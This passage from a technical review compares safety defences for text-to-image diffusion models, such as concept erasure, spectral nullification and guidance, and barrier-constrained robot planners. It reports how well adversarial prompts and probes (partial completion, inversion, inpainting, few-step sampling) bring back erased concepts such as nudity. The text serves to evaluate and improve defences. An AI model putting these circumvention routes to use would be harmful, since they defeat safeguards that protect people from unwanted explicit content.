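TASN uses weaker suppression on fewer directions than constant nullification. Its total suppression, counted as strength times the number of directions and summed over the steps, was only 39% as large. As expected, it preserved image quality better, with a CLIP score of 31.37 against 30.64. It also lowered attack success from 18.54% to 10.93%, even though one would expect weaker suppression to let more attacks through.

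The optimization cannot explain this. At every step, TASN suppresses only directions that constant nullification also suppresses, and never more strongly. So in the model, constant nullification must remove at least as much of the concept as TASN does, and TASN's only advantage should be quality.

Bandara and colleagues attribute the gain to timing, and support this with a comparison at equal total suppression. When they shrank the constant method's set of directions from 20% to 8%, attack success was 43.27%. This is a weak control because the smaller set also reduces suppression in the first steps, where it matters most. A better control would keep the full 20% and stop after eleven or twelve steps, which applies about as much total suppression as TASN. If the reductions in the window experiment are additive, attack success would then be around 25%. That is much lower than 43% but still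 far above 10.93%, so timing can explain only part of the gain.

The tests of the separate components suggest what else is at work:

| Variant | Attack success (%) | CLIP score × 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Constant nullification | 18.54 | 30.64 |
| Strength follows energy, full set of directions | 12.76 | 31.25 |
| Full strength, only active directions | 11.71 | 31.19 |
| TASN (both) | 10.93 | 31.37 |
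| TASN, more suppression away from the peak (γ = 0.5) | 9.88 | 31.07 |
| TASN, less suppression away from the peak (γ = 2) | 11.14 | 31.42 |

The third row keeps full strength at every step but suppresses only the active directions, and that restriction accounts for most of the improvement. Deleting directions that carry nothing of the concept therefore seems to make attacks more successful, perhaps because it also deletes harmless parts of the prompt, such as clothing or a setting, and leaves the model less to draw instead. The last two rows are consistent with this, although they differ by only two or three images in 205. Once TASN is restricted to active directions, more suppression away from the peak makes the result slightly safer. So it is mainly the set of suppressed directions that needs to shrink during the run. The strength can fall more slowly, though this lowers quality somewhat.

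### Choosing steps for each concept

Other developers choose which steps to train on based on how unevenly concepts form across generation steps. Mola and colleagues chose the training steps for SPARE by switching prompts partway through generation. *Concept Unlearning by Modeling Key Steps of Diffusion Process* (2025) presents a method that looks up the important steps in a table and fine-tunes the model only on those steps, which requires smaller changes to the weights.

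*SDErasure*, by Miao, Fang and colleagues, automatically chooses which steps to train on. It uses a diffusion classifier, which judges whether an image contains a concept by how much naming the concept improves the network's prediction of the noise. The method trains at the steps where the classifier responds most to the target concept. At those steps, the edited model learns to predict what the original would predict for a harmless substitute, called an anchor, although the method can also work without one. One further training term preserves the early steps, and another preserves other concepts. Miao and colleagues report that the method lowered FID from 9.51 to 6.74 while still removing the target concept.

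Bandara and colleagues compared several of these methods on the same attack prompts. The Ring-A-Bell results appear as a range because they used three sets of its prompts.

| Method | Steps it targets | P4D (%) | MMA-Diffusion (%) | Ring-A-Bell (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | – | 69.76 | 68.10 | 87–98 |
| ESD | All | 50.24 | 24.80 | 75–79 |
| ANT | After the first steps | 32.46 | 13.44 | 61–70 |
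| SDErasure | Selected for the concept | 17.68 | 16.77 | 66–77 |
| Spectral nullification | All, constant strength | 18.54 | 17.60 | 31–41 |
| TASN | All, varying strength | 10.93 | 12.23 | 10–30 |

On P4D, erasing at selected steps works about as well as constant nullification, but ANT, which leaves the first steps alone, works worse. On Ring-A-Bell, both trained methods that target only part of the run let through far more attacks than constant nullification. But ESD, which trains on every step, does equally badly, so the weakness may come more from how these methods edit the weights than from timing.

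### Adjusting to each prompt

TASN uses plain pairs of prompts to fix its schedule for a concept before generation begins, but an adversarial prompt might bring in the same concept later or by a different route. *SafeGuide* makes this objection to fixed schedules in general and reports that unsafe content emerges at different phases for different prompts. It uses a small network to set the timing and strength of a bell-shaped guidance curve for each prompt. The network is trained by reinforcement learning, trying out schedules and learning from the results. Because the curve has a single peak, SafeGuide can place the strongest guidance early or late, but it cannot return to full strength if the content reappears.

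Concept Removal Guidance has no planned schedule and instead measures at each step whether the concept is present. For the user's prompt c and the unwanted concept n, Choi and colleagues calculate

‖ε(x_t, c) − ε(x_t, ∅)‖² − ‖ε(x_t, c) − ε(x_t, n)‖²

This is positive when the prediction for the user's prompt lies closer to the prediction for the unwanted concept than to the one for an empty prompt. The presence score P adds up a weighted average of this quantity over the steps so far and a term for the current prediction of the finished image, which counts with weight k. If P is at or below a threshold τ, the sampler changes nothing. Otherwise it makes the smallest change to the prediction that brings P down to τ:

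ε̂ = ε(x_t, c) − ω[ε(x_t, n) − ε(x_t, ∅)]

ω = (P − τ)/(k‖ε(x_t, n) − ε(x_t, ∅)‖²)

The push therefore grows the further the concept exceeds the threshold, unlike the push from a plain negative prompt. In practice, Choi and colleagues multiply ω by a constant above 1 to remove the concept more reliably.

They compared this with a negative prompt of constant strength on three models. The figures are attack success rates on P4D, in per cent.

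| Model | No protection | Constant negative prompt | Concept Removal Guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 85.4 | 33.8 | 2.6 |
| SDXL | 74.8 | 20.5 | 6.0 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 67.5 | 13.9 | 6.0 |

On Stable Diffusion 1.4, the method also changed harmless images less than the constant prompt did, with an FID of 36.05 rather than 51.74 relative to the unprotected model's images. The advantage also held for violence, where adversarial prompts succeeded 25–30% of the time instead of 63–76%, though that rate is still unsafe. For Van Gogh's style, thirty people recognised the artist in 26% of the images, compared with 38% under the constant prompt and 84% without protection. The method depends on a well-chosen list of unwanted terms, and Choi and colleagues warn that attackers who adapt to the method may still get past it.

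Decoupled Safety Control goes further and decides at each step what kind of correction to make. *Decoupled Safety Control* (2026) describes it as an addition to an existing defence such as SAFREE or Safe Latent Diffusion. For each candidate correction it calculates how well the correction opposes the unsafe content and how much it would also damage the harmless part of the prompt. It discards candidates that would do too much damage and picks the one that best matches the unsafe evidence. If none qualifies, the step falls back on the original defence. The correction that the sampler finally applies is

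u_t = (1 − ρ_t)α_t ũ_t

where ũ_t is the chosen correction, α_t its strength and ρ_t the degree of release, from 0 to 1.

On MMA-Diffusion, adding this to SAFREE lowered attack success from 0.601 to 0.167. The developers then replaced one component at a time with SAFREE's own behaviour. Attack success rose most, to 0.492, when they replaced the component that sets α_t and ρ_t. Since SAFREE alone appears to stop early, this result supports using a constraint that can act later when the image requires it. However, the comparison isn't a clean test of timing, because the same component also controls strength and replacing any of the other four also raised attack success, to between 0.394 and 0.462.

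The benefit extended to other kinds of harm. On the CoPro prompts, the average probability of an inappropriate image fell from 0.153 with SAFREE alone to 0.088 with the addition. For illegal activity, it fell from 0.144 to 0.062. Adding Safe Denoiser's early push to SAFREE had instead raised it. On Stable Diffusion 3, the attack success rate on Ring-A-Bell fell from 0.278 to 0.038.

### When longer windows help and when they hurt

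These results seem to contradict the tests of Safety-Guided Flow, in which longer windows made attacks more successful. Steps 0–5 of thirty cover noise levels from 1.0 to 0.83, almost the same range as the shortest window that Kim and colleagues tested, and in both sets of experiments this range worked better than any later one. But adding later steps to the early window lowered attack success from 37.85% to 18.54% with spectral nullification and raised it with Safety-Guided Flow.

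The two methods act on different signals. Nullification blocks the route through which the prompt keeps steering the image toward nudity. If it stops after the early window, the remaining 57% of the concept energy reaches the image, so a longer window blocks more of it. Safety-Guided Flow leaves the prompt's influence in place and pushes the image away from stored pictures. Late in the run, that push probably disturbs the details more than it improves safety.

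Strength probably matters as much. Nullification can remove only what the concept contributes at that step, and its effect fades as the energy does. A push has no such limit, and the window tests of Safety-Guided Flow used a much stronger push than its main experiments. The comparison with TASN showed that indiscriminate suppression backfired to some extent even with nullification.

The difference in base defence explains less. Kim and colleagues ran their windows on top of SAFREE, which had already weakened the prompt in the first steps, while Bandara and colleagues ran theirs alone. Starting from SAFREE could shrink the measured benefit of any addition, but it doesn't explain why applying the constraint for longer did harm. If SAFREE stops early and restores the hostile prompt, a later constraint should have become more useful.

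A direct comparison supports the view that late action is not harmful in itself. *Decoupled Safety Control* reports results on the same model, prompts and base defence as Safety-Guided Flow, whose push ended at noise level 0.6. On MMA-Diffusion, the method that could act at any step let through 16.7% of attacks, against 42.3% for the early push, and had a better FID. The corrections also differ, so the whole gap cannot be due to timing. Still, the evidence seems to favour suppressing strongly at the start and then continuing more selectively, with a strength that depends on what the image or prompt still contains. Stopping altogether makes sense mainly for constraints that become crude or disruptive late in the run.

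### How far the measurements reach

Nearly all the direct evidence on timing in these studies concerns nudity in Stable Diffusion 1.4, measured with NudeNet. This includes the window experiment, the tests of TASN's components, and the window tests of Safety-Guided Flow. Bandara and colleagues repeated only the energy measurements on SDXL, so they confirmed when concepts are active in that model but not when suppressing them works. *Concept Removal Guidance* and *Decoupled Safety Control* report results on newer models, but neither compares different windows on them.

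Even on the old model, papers report very different results for the same defence. For the strong setting of Safe Latent Diffusion on P4D, Bandara and colleagues report an attack success rate of 11.71%, while Choi and colleagues report 91.4%. For ESD, Bandara and colleagues report the higher rate, 50.24% compared with 15.2%. Both teams use NudeNet with a threshold of 0.6, but they differ in the sampler, the number of steps and apparently the selection of prompts, and they may have used different versions of ESD. These differences in reported rates are larger than most of the effects of timing.

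Bandara and colleagues tested the 36 concepts other than nudity with twenty prompts each and used CLIP to check whether the concept was still visible. TASN left it visible in 25.6% of images for content, 36.7% for objects and 41.2% for styles, compared with 38.5%, 45.2% and 54.8% for constant nullification. Their energy curves suggest that an early window should fail more often for styles, which stay active until about step 22 of 30. They ran the window experiment only for nudity, so there is no comparable measurement of how much the later steps contribute to removing an artist's style.

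## What resurfaces outside the guarded steps

An attack prompt changes the words of a request and leaves the sampling process as the developer designed it. People can also change the process by starting from a picture instead of pure noise, adding noise along the way, or using far fewer steps. A constraint may then miss the steps its developer wanted it to cover.

### Letting the original model begin

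In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when erasure is missing from the early steps. In their partial diffusion completion test, the original Stable Diffusion 1.4 runs the first 5 or 10 of 50 steps, down to noise level 0.9 or 0.8. A model with the concept erased then finishes the picture, and a classifier checks whether the concept appears.

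The test covered ten objects and three artistic styles, and two versions of ESD along with five other erasers:

- UCE recalculates the cross-attention weights in one go, so that the text of the concept has the effect that harmless text used to have.
- RECE repeats such an edit. After each round it finds the text representation that would still produce the concept, and erases that too.
- STEREO searches for adversarial prompts that bring the concept back, then fine-tunes the model against them.
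- Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training, which makes pictures of the concept less likely.
- The task vector method trains a copy to produce the concept more often, then moves the original weights in the opposite direction.

| Method | Ordinary prompt (%) | Original ran 5 steps (%) | Original ran 10 steps (%) | Extra noise (%) | Unrelated concepts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4 | 42.7 | 62.1 | 21.9 | 75.0 |
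| ESD-x | 3.6 | 37.8 | 54.8 | 30.7 | 71.3 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 36.5 | 45.4 | 13.0 | 71.7 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 32.5 | 36.9 | 27.7 | 70.4 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 3.2 | 21.2 | 1.1 | 52.8 |
| Task vector | 2.2 | 2.4 | 6.1 | 11.0 | 60.4 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 1.1 | 3.2 | 2.7 | 52.2 |

The first four columns of figures give the share of images in which the classifier recognised the erased concept. The last column gives the share in which it recognised a concept the model was supposed to keep.

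Partial completion in effect makes each weight edit start late. UCE lets through 4.4% when it covers all fifty steps, 42.7% when it misses the first five, and 62.1% when it misses the first ten. The unedited model scores 78.0%, so missing ten steps removes most of the protection. This fits the other evidence that much of a picture is determined very early, and it is a reason for caution about methods that deliberately leave the first steps alone.

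The same missing steps matter much less for gradient ascent and the task vector method. The models they produce also draw unrelated concepts less reliably, but general damage cannot explain the whole difference. The gradient ascent model still drew 52.2% of unrelated concepts recognisably, yet it finished only 1.1% of the pictures that the original model had begun. A model that never learned the concept would be a useful further control, since a half-visible church may be easy to finish without knowing much about churches.

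### Avoiding a concept or destroying it

Lu and colleagues explain these differences with two models of erasure. In guidance-based avoidance, the prompt no longer leads to the concept, but the model can still generate it. In destruction-based removal, the model becomes unlikely to generate the concept at all, so the prompt leads to a similar concept instead.

Further probes tested for signs of the two mechanisms. One adds extra random noise after every step, which lets the image drift from the path the edited model would normally follow. This brought the concept back in 22–31% of cases for models edited with UCE and both versions of ESD, but rarely for those edited with gradient ascent or STEREO. These rates are based on the best of 24 attempts, so a single attempt would succeed less often. Still, the probe uses no hostile prompt or picture of the concept.

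The inpainting probe cuts a square out of the middle of a picture of the concept and has the edited model fill the hole. The model edited with the task vector method still filled in a recognisable *Starry Night*, although it resisted most other probes. The classification rates for this probe, 62–69% for every eraser, are weak evidence of what the models filled in, because the classifier saw the whole picture and the hole covered only about a fifth of it. Lu and colleagues also calculated a CLIP score inside the hole alone. Multiplied by 100, it was 29.5 for the original model, 26.9 for UCE, 24.8 for gradient ascent and 22.7 for STEREO. By this measure, the erasers reduced what the model could fill in.

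They also gradually increased the strength of each edit and watched what replaced the concept. Gradient ascent and the task vector method produced a consistent substitute, as expected if they destroy the concept, while ESD produced more varied pictures.

STEREO doesn't fit neatly on either side of this division. It appears to destroy the target concept when an evaluator searches for hostile inputs or adds noise, but it finishes 21.2% of the pictures that the original model ran for ten steps. The three methods that best resisted early handover also kept the fewest unrelated concepts, so a developer who wants both safety and general quality can't simply choose the most destructive method.

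### The smallest push that brings a concept back

Each of these probes tests one route back to the concept. Zhu (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Attacks*, tries to measure how far away the concept is by any route. Least-action auditing leaves the model's weights and the prompt unchanged, adds a small push at each sampling step, and searches for the cheapest set of pushes that makes the concept appear. If u_t is the push at a step of length Δt, the cost is

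½Σ_t‖u_t‖²Δt

In theory, the lowest possible cost equals the negative logarithm of the probability that the model produces the concept without any push. The argument has four steps:

1. A sampler of the random kind adds Gaussian noise at each step. Shifting noise of variance 1 by an amount u gives a new distribution whose Kullback–Leibler divergence from the old one is u²/2. This divergence is the average logarithm of how much more likely the new distribution makes its own samples.
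2. The divergences of successive steps add up, so the total cost of the pushes is the divergence between the pushed runs and the model's ordinary runs.
3. Let P be the probability that an ordinary run ends with the concept. Keeping only those runs gives a distribution that always shows it. Each of these runs is now 1/P times as likely as before, so the divergence is ln(1/P), which is −ln P. A push that reacts to the current image can reproduce exactly this distribution.
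4. No successful push can cost less, because raising the probability of an event from P to 1 always needs a divergence of at least −ln P.

A concept that appears in one run in a hundred would therefore score 4.6, and one that appears in one run in ten thousand would score 9.2.

The practical estimate is much cruder. Zhu's search uses a sampler without random noise and may miss the lowest-cost path. It counts the concept as present only when two image-recognition models, CLIP and DINOv2, both detect it. For nudity, it gave estimates of 3.9 for UCE, 75.5 for ESD and 224.5 for RECE. For comparison, Zhu generated 1,500 images from each model with explicit prompts and counted nudity with NudeNet. The residual leak, the rate at which an erased concept still appears in ordinary use, was 16.4% for UCE, 9.8% for ESD and 1.4% for RECE. Taken literally, those rates correspond to values of only 1.8,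 2.3 and 4.3. The order is right, but the estimate for RECE is about fifty times too high, and Zhu relies only on the ranks.

Across 18 combinations of a concept (five objects and nudity) and an eraser, the rank correlation between cost and leak was −0.76, where −1 would be a perfect inverse order. When two erasers were compared on the same concept, the one with the higher cost leaked less in all 18 comparisons. Eleven of these were easy to get right because they included Safe Latent Diffusion, which had near-zero cost and barely reduced the leak. The pattern also held in the seven comparisons without it.

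A much simpler measure, the distance between the edited and original weights, did almost as well. When Zhu fitted each predictor on the other concepts and applied it to the one left out, weight distance ordered 18 of 19 pairs correctly and the audit ordered all 18 correctly. But the audit does not need the original weights. It is better for choosing between two erasers than for certifying one, though. UCE's cost for "gas pump" was 286, higher than RECE's for nudity, and UCE still leaked "gas pump" 26% of the time.

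Zhu also tested when the push matters, by deleting the early or late half of each solution and rerunning the model from the same noise. Whenever the total push was substantial, nearly all of it was in the early half. For the concept "parachute" under UCE, the success rate stayed at 100% without the late half but fell to 33% without the early half. For "church" under RECE, deleting either half reduced the success rate to zero, even though the late half accounted for only about 3% of the total push. The smallest push that restores an erased concept thus acts mostly in the early steps, but an attacker may have to control the late steps too if the erasure is thorough.

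Zhu also used the same paths, together with leaked images, to repair the models by finding text directions that still led to the concept and erasing them from the weights. This reduced UCE's nudity leak rate from 16.2% to zero in 1,500 images. Erasing the same number of random directions reduced it to 1.4%, so most of that gain did not depend on the audit. But for "church" under RECE, erasing random directions raised the leak rate from 7.1% to 8.8%, while erasing the directions from the audit reduced it to 2.1% but made image quality considerably worse.

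### One model, two very different leak rates

The most striking result in Zhu's audit came from Safe Latent Diffusion, which steers the sampler without changing the weights. The table shows the share of images that NudeNet flagged for the explicit prompts and for I2P's sexual prompts.

| Method | Explicit prompts (%) | I2P, sexual prompts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 88.2 | 19.7 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 85.5 | 14.1 |
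| UCE | 16.4 | 9.9 |
| ESD | 9.8 | 1.9 |
| RECE | 1.4 | 1.4 |

Zhu describes the I2P prompts as close to those for which Safe Latent Diffusion was tuned, and attributes the sixfold difference in nudity between I2P and explicit prompts to suppression that depends on the prompt. Part of the difference arises because the unprotected model also produces four and a half times as much nudity under explicit prompts. A fairer comparison is with the unprotected model, relative to which Safe Latent Diffusion removed 28% of the flagged images on I2P and 3% under explicit prompts. These figures still support Zhu's conclusion, though Zhu tested only one strength of the method.

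Two other detectors ranked the erasers in the same order as NudeNet but gave very different absolute rates. The first, which judges the whole image instead of looking for exposed body parts, flagged 44.3% of the unprotected model's images, while NudeNet flagged 88.2%. For UCE, it flagged more than NudeNet, 20.2% compared with 16.4%. The second, based on CLIP, flagged between 29% and 99% of samples in a comparison where NudeNet flagged between 0.8% and 18%. Agreement on individual images was poor, with Cohen's kappa never exceeding 0.21 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

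Even ranking methods across studies requires care. Lu and colleagues found the erased object in 4.4% of UCE's images, averaged over ten objects, while Zhu found an erased church in 85.9% and an erased garbage truck in 76.7%. Both objects are also in Lu and colleagues' set. Zhu counted an object if it was among the classifier's top five guesses, whereas Lu and colleagues counted it only if it was the top guess. The two studies may also have used different versions of UCE.

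### Editing an existing picture

Ordinary image editing changes which stages of generation run. SDEdit, a common technique, adds noise to the user's picture up to an intermediate level, then removes the noise using a new prompt. Stopping short of pure noise preserves the original layout.

A constraint that acts only early can be skipped during editing. If an edit starts at noise level 0.6, the sampler never passes through the early range in which Safe Denoiser or Safety-Guided Flow acts, so the constraint has no effect even though it is switched on. A developer can avoid this by tying the constraint's range to the steps the editor runs. *Differential Vector Erasure* (2026), which steers away from a concept and towards a harmless substitute, does this by applying its correction within the editor's loop of steps.

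Other editors use inversion, running the sampler backwards to find the noise that would produce the user's picture. Generation then starts from that noise and passes through every step, so a weight edit can act throughout, but it often fails anyway. *M-ErasureBench* (Weng, Liao and colleagues, 2025) tested erasers on ten kinds of object. With ordinary text prompts, ESD reduced the share of images that contained the object from 96.1% to 26.5%, and UCE reduced it to 18.5%. When generation started from inverted noise with an empty prompt, and the tester had access to the edited model, the share exceeded 90%.

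Das, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Do Concept Replacement Techniques Really Erase Unacceptable Concepts?*, obtained a similar result for nudity, celebrities and copyrighted characters. They applied UCE and two other erasers to Stable Diffusion 1.5, then had it reconstruct pictures of the erased concepts with an empty prompt. For nudity, the reconstruction error was 12.2 with or without erasure. A celebrity detector still recognised the people in more than 80% of the reconstructions. Das and colleagues suspect that the erasers depend too much on the text. UCE changes how the prompt affects the image, so it has nothing to change when the prompt is empty.

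They also conclude that the weights responsible for the concept must still be there, which does not follow. The type of inversion they used records the noise needed at each step to reconstruct the picture. It can therefore reproduce a picture even if the network has no representation of its subject, because the recorded noise supplies the missing information. The result does show that erasure will not stop an editor from returning forbidden content that the user supplied. Reconstruction tests cannot show whether erasure prevents an editor from adding nudity to a harmless photograph, which is probably the greater danger.

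A constraint in the middle of the run can recover some of the lost protection. At one chosen step, Weng and colleagues use the original model's attention maps to find the region containing the erased concept, replace it with fresh noise, and let the edited model fill it in again. This lowered the share of images with the concept by up to 40% in the hardest setting. It works where the weight edit alone fails because it removes the information that came with the picture.

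### Samplers with one to four steps

Fast samplers cause a different problem because they have few early steps to guard. Choi and Yoon (2026), in *Safe Few-Step Generation via Velocity Editing*, point out that a guard limited to the first 20% of the run, as in Safety-Guided Flow, covers none of the steps in a four-step run. (With equal spacing, the first step goes from noise level 1 to 0.75, so counting any step that starts in the guarded range would give the guard one step.) Methods that rely on many small corrections also have fewer steps in which to accumulate them, and making each correction larger can ruin the image.

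Their own method, VESFlow, changes the direction of travel that a flow-matching model predicts. It aims for the direction that the model would predict if only safe images existed. By Bayes' rule, the two directions differ by a term that depends on how the probability of a safe result changes with the current image. Choi and Yoon estimate that probability by applying a classifier to the predicted clean image x̂_0. If g is the classifier's probability that this image is unsafe, the correction is

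Δv = [t/(1 − t)] × ∇g(x̂_0)/(1 − g(x̂_0))

The sampler moves against the predicted direction as it removes noise, so adding Δv makes the result less unsafe. The correction grows as g approaches 1 and almost vanishes for clearly safe images. The first factor makes it strongest at high noise levels, and Choi and Yoon cap this factor because it is infinite at t = 1. With four equal steps and the cap from their four-step model, the factor is about 17 at the first step, then 2.9, 1.0 and 0.3. VESFlow is therefore stage-spanning, but the first step gets about four fifths of the total weight.

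They tested it on a small version of FLUX with eight steps and on a four-step model distilled from it. The figures are attack success rates for nudity, in per cent.

| Method | 8 steps, Ring-A-Bell | 8 steps, MMA-Diffusion | 4 steps, Ring-A-Bell | 4 steps, MMA-Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 64.6 | 66.5 | 70.9 | 41.7 |
| Safety-Guided Flow | 72.2 | 63.2 | 65.8 | 33.0 |
| Differential Vector Erasure | 29.1 | 18.5 | 57.0 | 33.1 |
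| VESFlow | 26.6 | 5.2 | 15.2 | 7.5 |

VESFlow did this with almost no change in FID or CLIP score on harmless prompts. It protected less well against violence, where 49.6% of attacks still succeeded in four steps. Choi and Yoon tested only the FLUX family.

Safety-Guided Flow did poorly partly because the published version adds fresh noise after each correction, and a short run has few later steps to remove it. Without that noise, attack success at eight steps fell from 72.2% to 60.8%, slightly better than with no protection. The narrow window was not the cause, because Choi and Yoon let the method act over the full run.

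Leaving out VESFlow's correction at the first step raised attack success from 26.6% to 58.2% at eight steps, close to the unprotected 64.6%. At four steps, it raised attack success from 15.2% to 26.6%. Because the first correction is also by far the strongest, these tests cannot separate the effect of correcting early from the effect of correcting strongly.

Weight edits act at every step of a fast model, but they also become less effective. In *Haste Makes Waste?*, Ziv and Sharif (2026) used 1,000 explicit prompts to compare two full-length models with four-step versions distilled from them. The table gives the percentage of images in which NudeNet detected nudity. EraseAnything is an eraser for flow-matching models, and DICE is Ziv and Sharif's own method.

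| Model | Steps | No erasure | ESD | EraseAnything | UCE | DICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD3.5 Large | 28 | 24.3 | 8.2 | 14.8 | 18.5 | – |
| SD3.5 Turbo | 4 | 32.3 | 15.0 | 29.9 | 22.5 | 3.2 |
| FLUX Dev | 50 | 25.6 | 5.7 | 8.2 | 21.1 | – |
| FLUX SCFM | 4 | 32.8 | 8.4 | 16.3 | 27.8 | 5.3 |

The fast models produced more nudity even without erasure. *Enabling Preference-driven Unlearning in Few-step Distilled Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) likewise reports that unwanted concepts can pass from the base model to its fast version and become stronger there. Running the same model for fewer steps had a smaller effect. Cutting FLUX Dev from 50 steps to 16 raised its nudity rate from 25.6% to 28.1% without erasure, and from 8.2% to 10.0% with EraseAnything.

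Ziv and Sharif trace part of the failure to how developers train fast models. Erasers such as ESD push against the direction given by the difference between the predictions with and without the concept in the prompt. Distillation usually builds guidance into the prompted prediction but not into the one for an empty prompt, which distorts that direction. In SD3.5 Turbo, it had a cosine similarity of only 0.30 with the direction in SD3.5 Large. The distortion is greatest at high noise levels, where an eraser trains if it follows a four-step sampler.

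DICE therefore trains on noise levels drawn evenly from 0 to 1, using finished pictures mixed with fresh noise, and penalises any departure from the unedited fast model. The even spread mainly protects image quality. When Ziv and Sharif trained on the fast model's own sampling path instead, detected nudity fell further on both models in the table, but the images became visibly worse. DICE also remains open to attack, with 12–32% of Ring-A-Bell prompts still producing nudity on the three fast models they tested.

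### Unguarded steps and remaining knowledge

Some of these failures clearly occur because the guard is inactive during some steps. A guard on the early steps cannot act if an editor skips them, and UCE fails ten times as often when it is not applied during the first five steps. But UCE, ESD and RECE normally run at every step, so an unguarded stage cannot explain their leaks under ordinary prompts. Nor can it explain why concepts return when an evaluator only adds noise. In both cases, the edited weights can still produce the concept.

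In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) looked for such remaining ability inside the network. They recorded how the original model's internal activity changes when a prompt names a concept, used sparse autoencoders to reduce that change to a few dozen features, and added the result to the edited model's activity at every step. They used the same addition for all test prompts. In models edited with UCE, a detector then found the erased concept in 76% of images for cats, all images for bicycles and 59% for nudity. Adding random features of the same size almost never had this effect. Monet's style did not return under any of the six erasers, and most other styles and copyrighted characters rarely returned.

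The comparison between erasers suggests that training at selected steps is not the main weakness. SDErasure trains only at the steps where the concept is most active, and its four erased objects returned in 69–81% of images, compared with 62–100% for UCE and 69–100% for ESD-x. But the addition carries information from the original model, and Shi and colleagues caution that the edited model may be building the concept from that information rather than retrieving it. Some images also showed only a matching texture or part.

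In Lu and colleagues' partial-completion test, all the erasers missed the same five steps, but the recovery rate still ranged from 1.1% to 42.7%, depending on what the edited model could do with the picture it received. Missing steps are therefore most dangerous when the model can still finish the concept in the remaining steps. This is normally the case with guidance and prompt filters, which don't change the model's weights.

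Lu and colleagues ran the handover in only one direction. The reverse test, in which an erased model starts and the original finishes, would show directly how safe it is to stop a constraint early. The closest evidence is the test of Safety-Guided Flow with SAFREE, where nudity rarely returned even though both guards had apparently stopped well before the end. There is no comparable test for objects and styles, which can depend on later steps.

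## Hard limits enforced along the sampling path

Methods that suppress nudity lower the share of unsafe images, but none can guarantee that the next image will be safe. A guarantee is possible, at least in principle, when a program can check the constraint exactly, such as whether a robot's path crosses an obstacle or a joint bends beyond its limit. Some robot planners use diffusion models, which start with a sequence of random waypoints and denoise them together into a route. Developers can enforce the limits on the finished route only, or at every denoising step.

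### Control barrier functions

The usual tool is a control barrier function, the same kind of function h(x) as in Kim and colleagues' theorem on image safety, negative only for forbidden states. For a round obstacle of radius r centred at the origin, h(x) = ‖x‖² − r² will do. The sampler then has to obey one rule at every step:

h(x_next) ≥ (1 − a)h(x_now), with 0 < a ≤ 1

If h is nonnegative now, the right-hand side is also nonnegative, so h stays nonnegative at the next step and every later one. With a = 0.1, h may fall from 2 to 1.8 and then to 1.62, but never below zero. For h to count as a control barrier function, a correction that satisfies the rule must always exist.

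If the model's next state x′ obeys the rule, the sampler leaves it unchanged. Otherwise, the sampler adds the smallest correction that makes x′ obey the rule. The shortfall is s = (1 − a)h(x_now) − h(x′), and the correction is approximately s∇h/‖∇h‖², which moves x′ straight towards the allowed side.

Generation starts from noise, which nearly always violates the limit, and the rule only makes the violation shrink at each step. At a = 0.1, a state with h = −2 must rise to at least −1.8, then −1.62, and after fifty steps it may still violate the limit, with h = −0.01.

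### Projecting once or at every step

The simplest approach lets the sampler run freely and then moves the finished output to the nearest allowed point, an operation called projection. Christopher, Baek and Fioretto (2024), in *Constrained Synthesis with Projected Diffusion Models*, compared this with projecting after every update:

x ← P[x + γ∇log p(x) + √(2γ)ε]

The term in brackets is an ordinary sampling update with step size γ, which combines a small move towards more probable outputs with random noise ε. P returns the allowed point nearest to the result.

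The tests compared both approaches on two maps with obstacles that were absent from the training data. An ordinary diffusion planner found a collision-free path in 77.1% of runs on one map and 53.3% on the other. Passing its finished paths to an optimization solver left both rates unchanged, and a single final projection did not help. Projecting at every step raised both rates to 100%. A solver that starts from a badly blocked path can fail to find a way around the obstacles, whereas repeated projection keeps the path close to a workable one as it forms.

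*D-SafeMPC* (Sayar, Daş and colleagues, 2026) describes the same difficulty with robot arms, where a poor path from the diffusion model can prevent the controller from finding a safe one. The method therefore steers the sampler with barrier functions and lets the controller refine the path at each denoising step. In simulation, this improved both safety and task success over earlier methods.

The formal guarantee for projection covers only convex sets, where every point on a straight line between two allowed points is also allowed. The space around an obstacle is not convex, so the 100% figure is an experimental result. For a convex set, the last projection alone would guarantee the limit, but the earlier ones preserve quality by keeping the last correction small. When Christopher and colleagues generated images of materials with a required share of pores, a single correction at the end visibly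 damaged the images, while projecting throughout met the requirement exactly and matched the unconstrained model's quality.

Projecting at every step can reduce quality. For human figures in motion, it stopped feet from sinking into the floor or floating above it, but FID worsened from 0.63 to 0.71. The bigger drawback is speed. A path took 383 seconds instead of 0.56, although Christopher and colleagues had not optimized their code. When speed matters, they suggest starting the projections later in the run.

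### Waypoints that get stuck

*SafeDiffuser* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) enforces a barrier at every denoising step instead. This is gentler than projection because a waypoint inside an obstacle has to move out gradually rather than all at once. Each step solves a small optimization problem to find the change that satisfies the barrier and is closest to the one the model proposed.

Xiao and colleagues prove that the finished route obeys the limit "with almost probability 1". They need the qualification because the rule only brings a forbidden waypoint ever closer to the boundary, and the proof relies on the sampler's random noise to push it across. In a maze with two obstacles, the basic version's worst violations were below one millionth, which they attribute to possible computation errors or to gaps between the sampled points.

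The barrier lowered the maze score from 1.016 to 0.770 and raised the computing time per step from 0.007 to 0.106 seconds. Classifier guidance, which only pushes softly, lowered the score further, to 0.502, and the routes still crossed both obstacles. But for a robot arm, the barrier raised the reward from 0.650 to 0.925, perhaps because respecting the joint limits also prevented collisions.

The barrier can also break the route, because it permanently keeps a waypoint that is outside an obstacle from entering it. Early in sampling, a waypoint's position is mostly noise, so it may start on the wrong side of an obstacle. When the model later moves it toward its neighbours, it gets stuck at the boundary, and the route jumps from that waypoint to the next. Xiao and colleagues call this a local trap. *SafeFlowMatcher* (2025) widens the definition to include jumps away from the boundary, because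 a barrier that acts too strongly or too early can leave a route incomplete even where no waypoint touches an obstacle.

Xiao and colleagues offer two remedies, and both weaken the barrier in the early steps. One lets the sampler break the rule at a price, and phases this freedom out as the noise falls. The other replaces the limit h(x) ≥ 0 with

h(x) + e(t) ≥ 0

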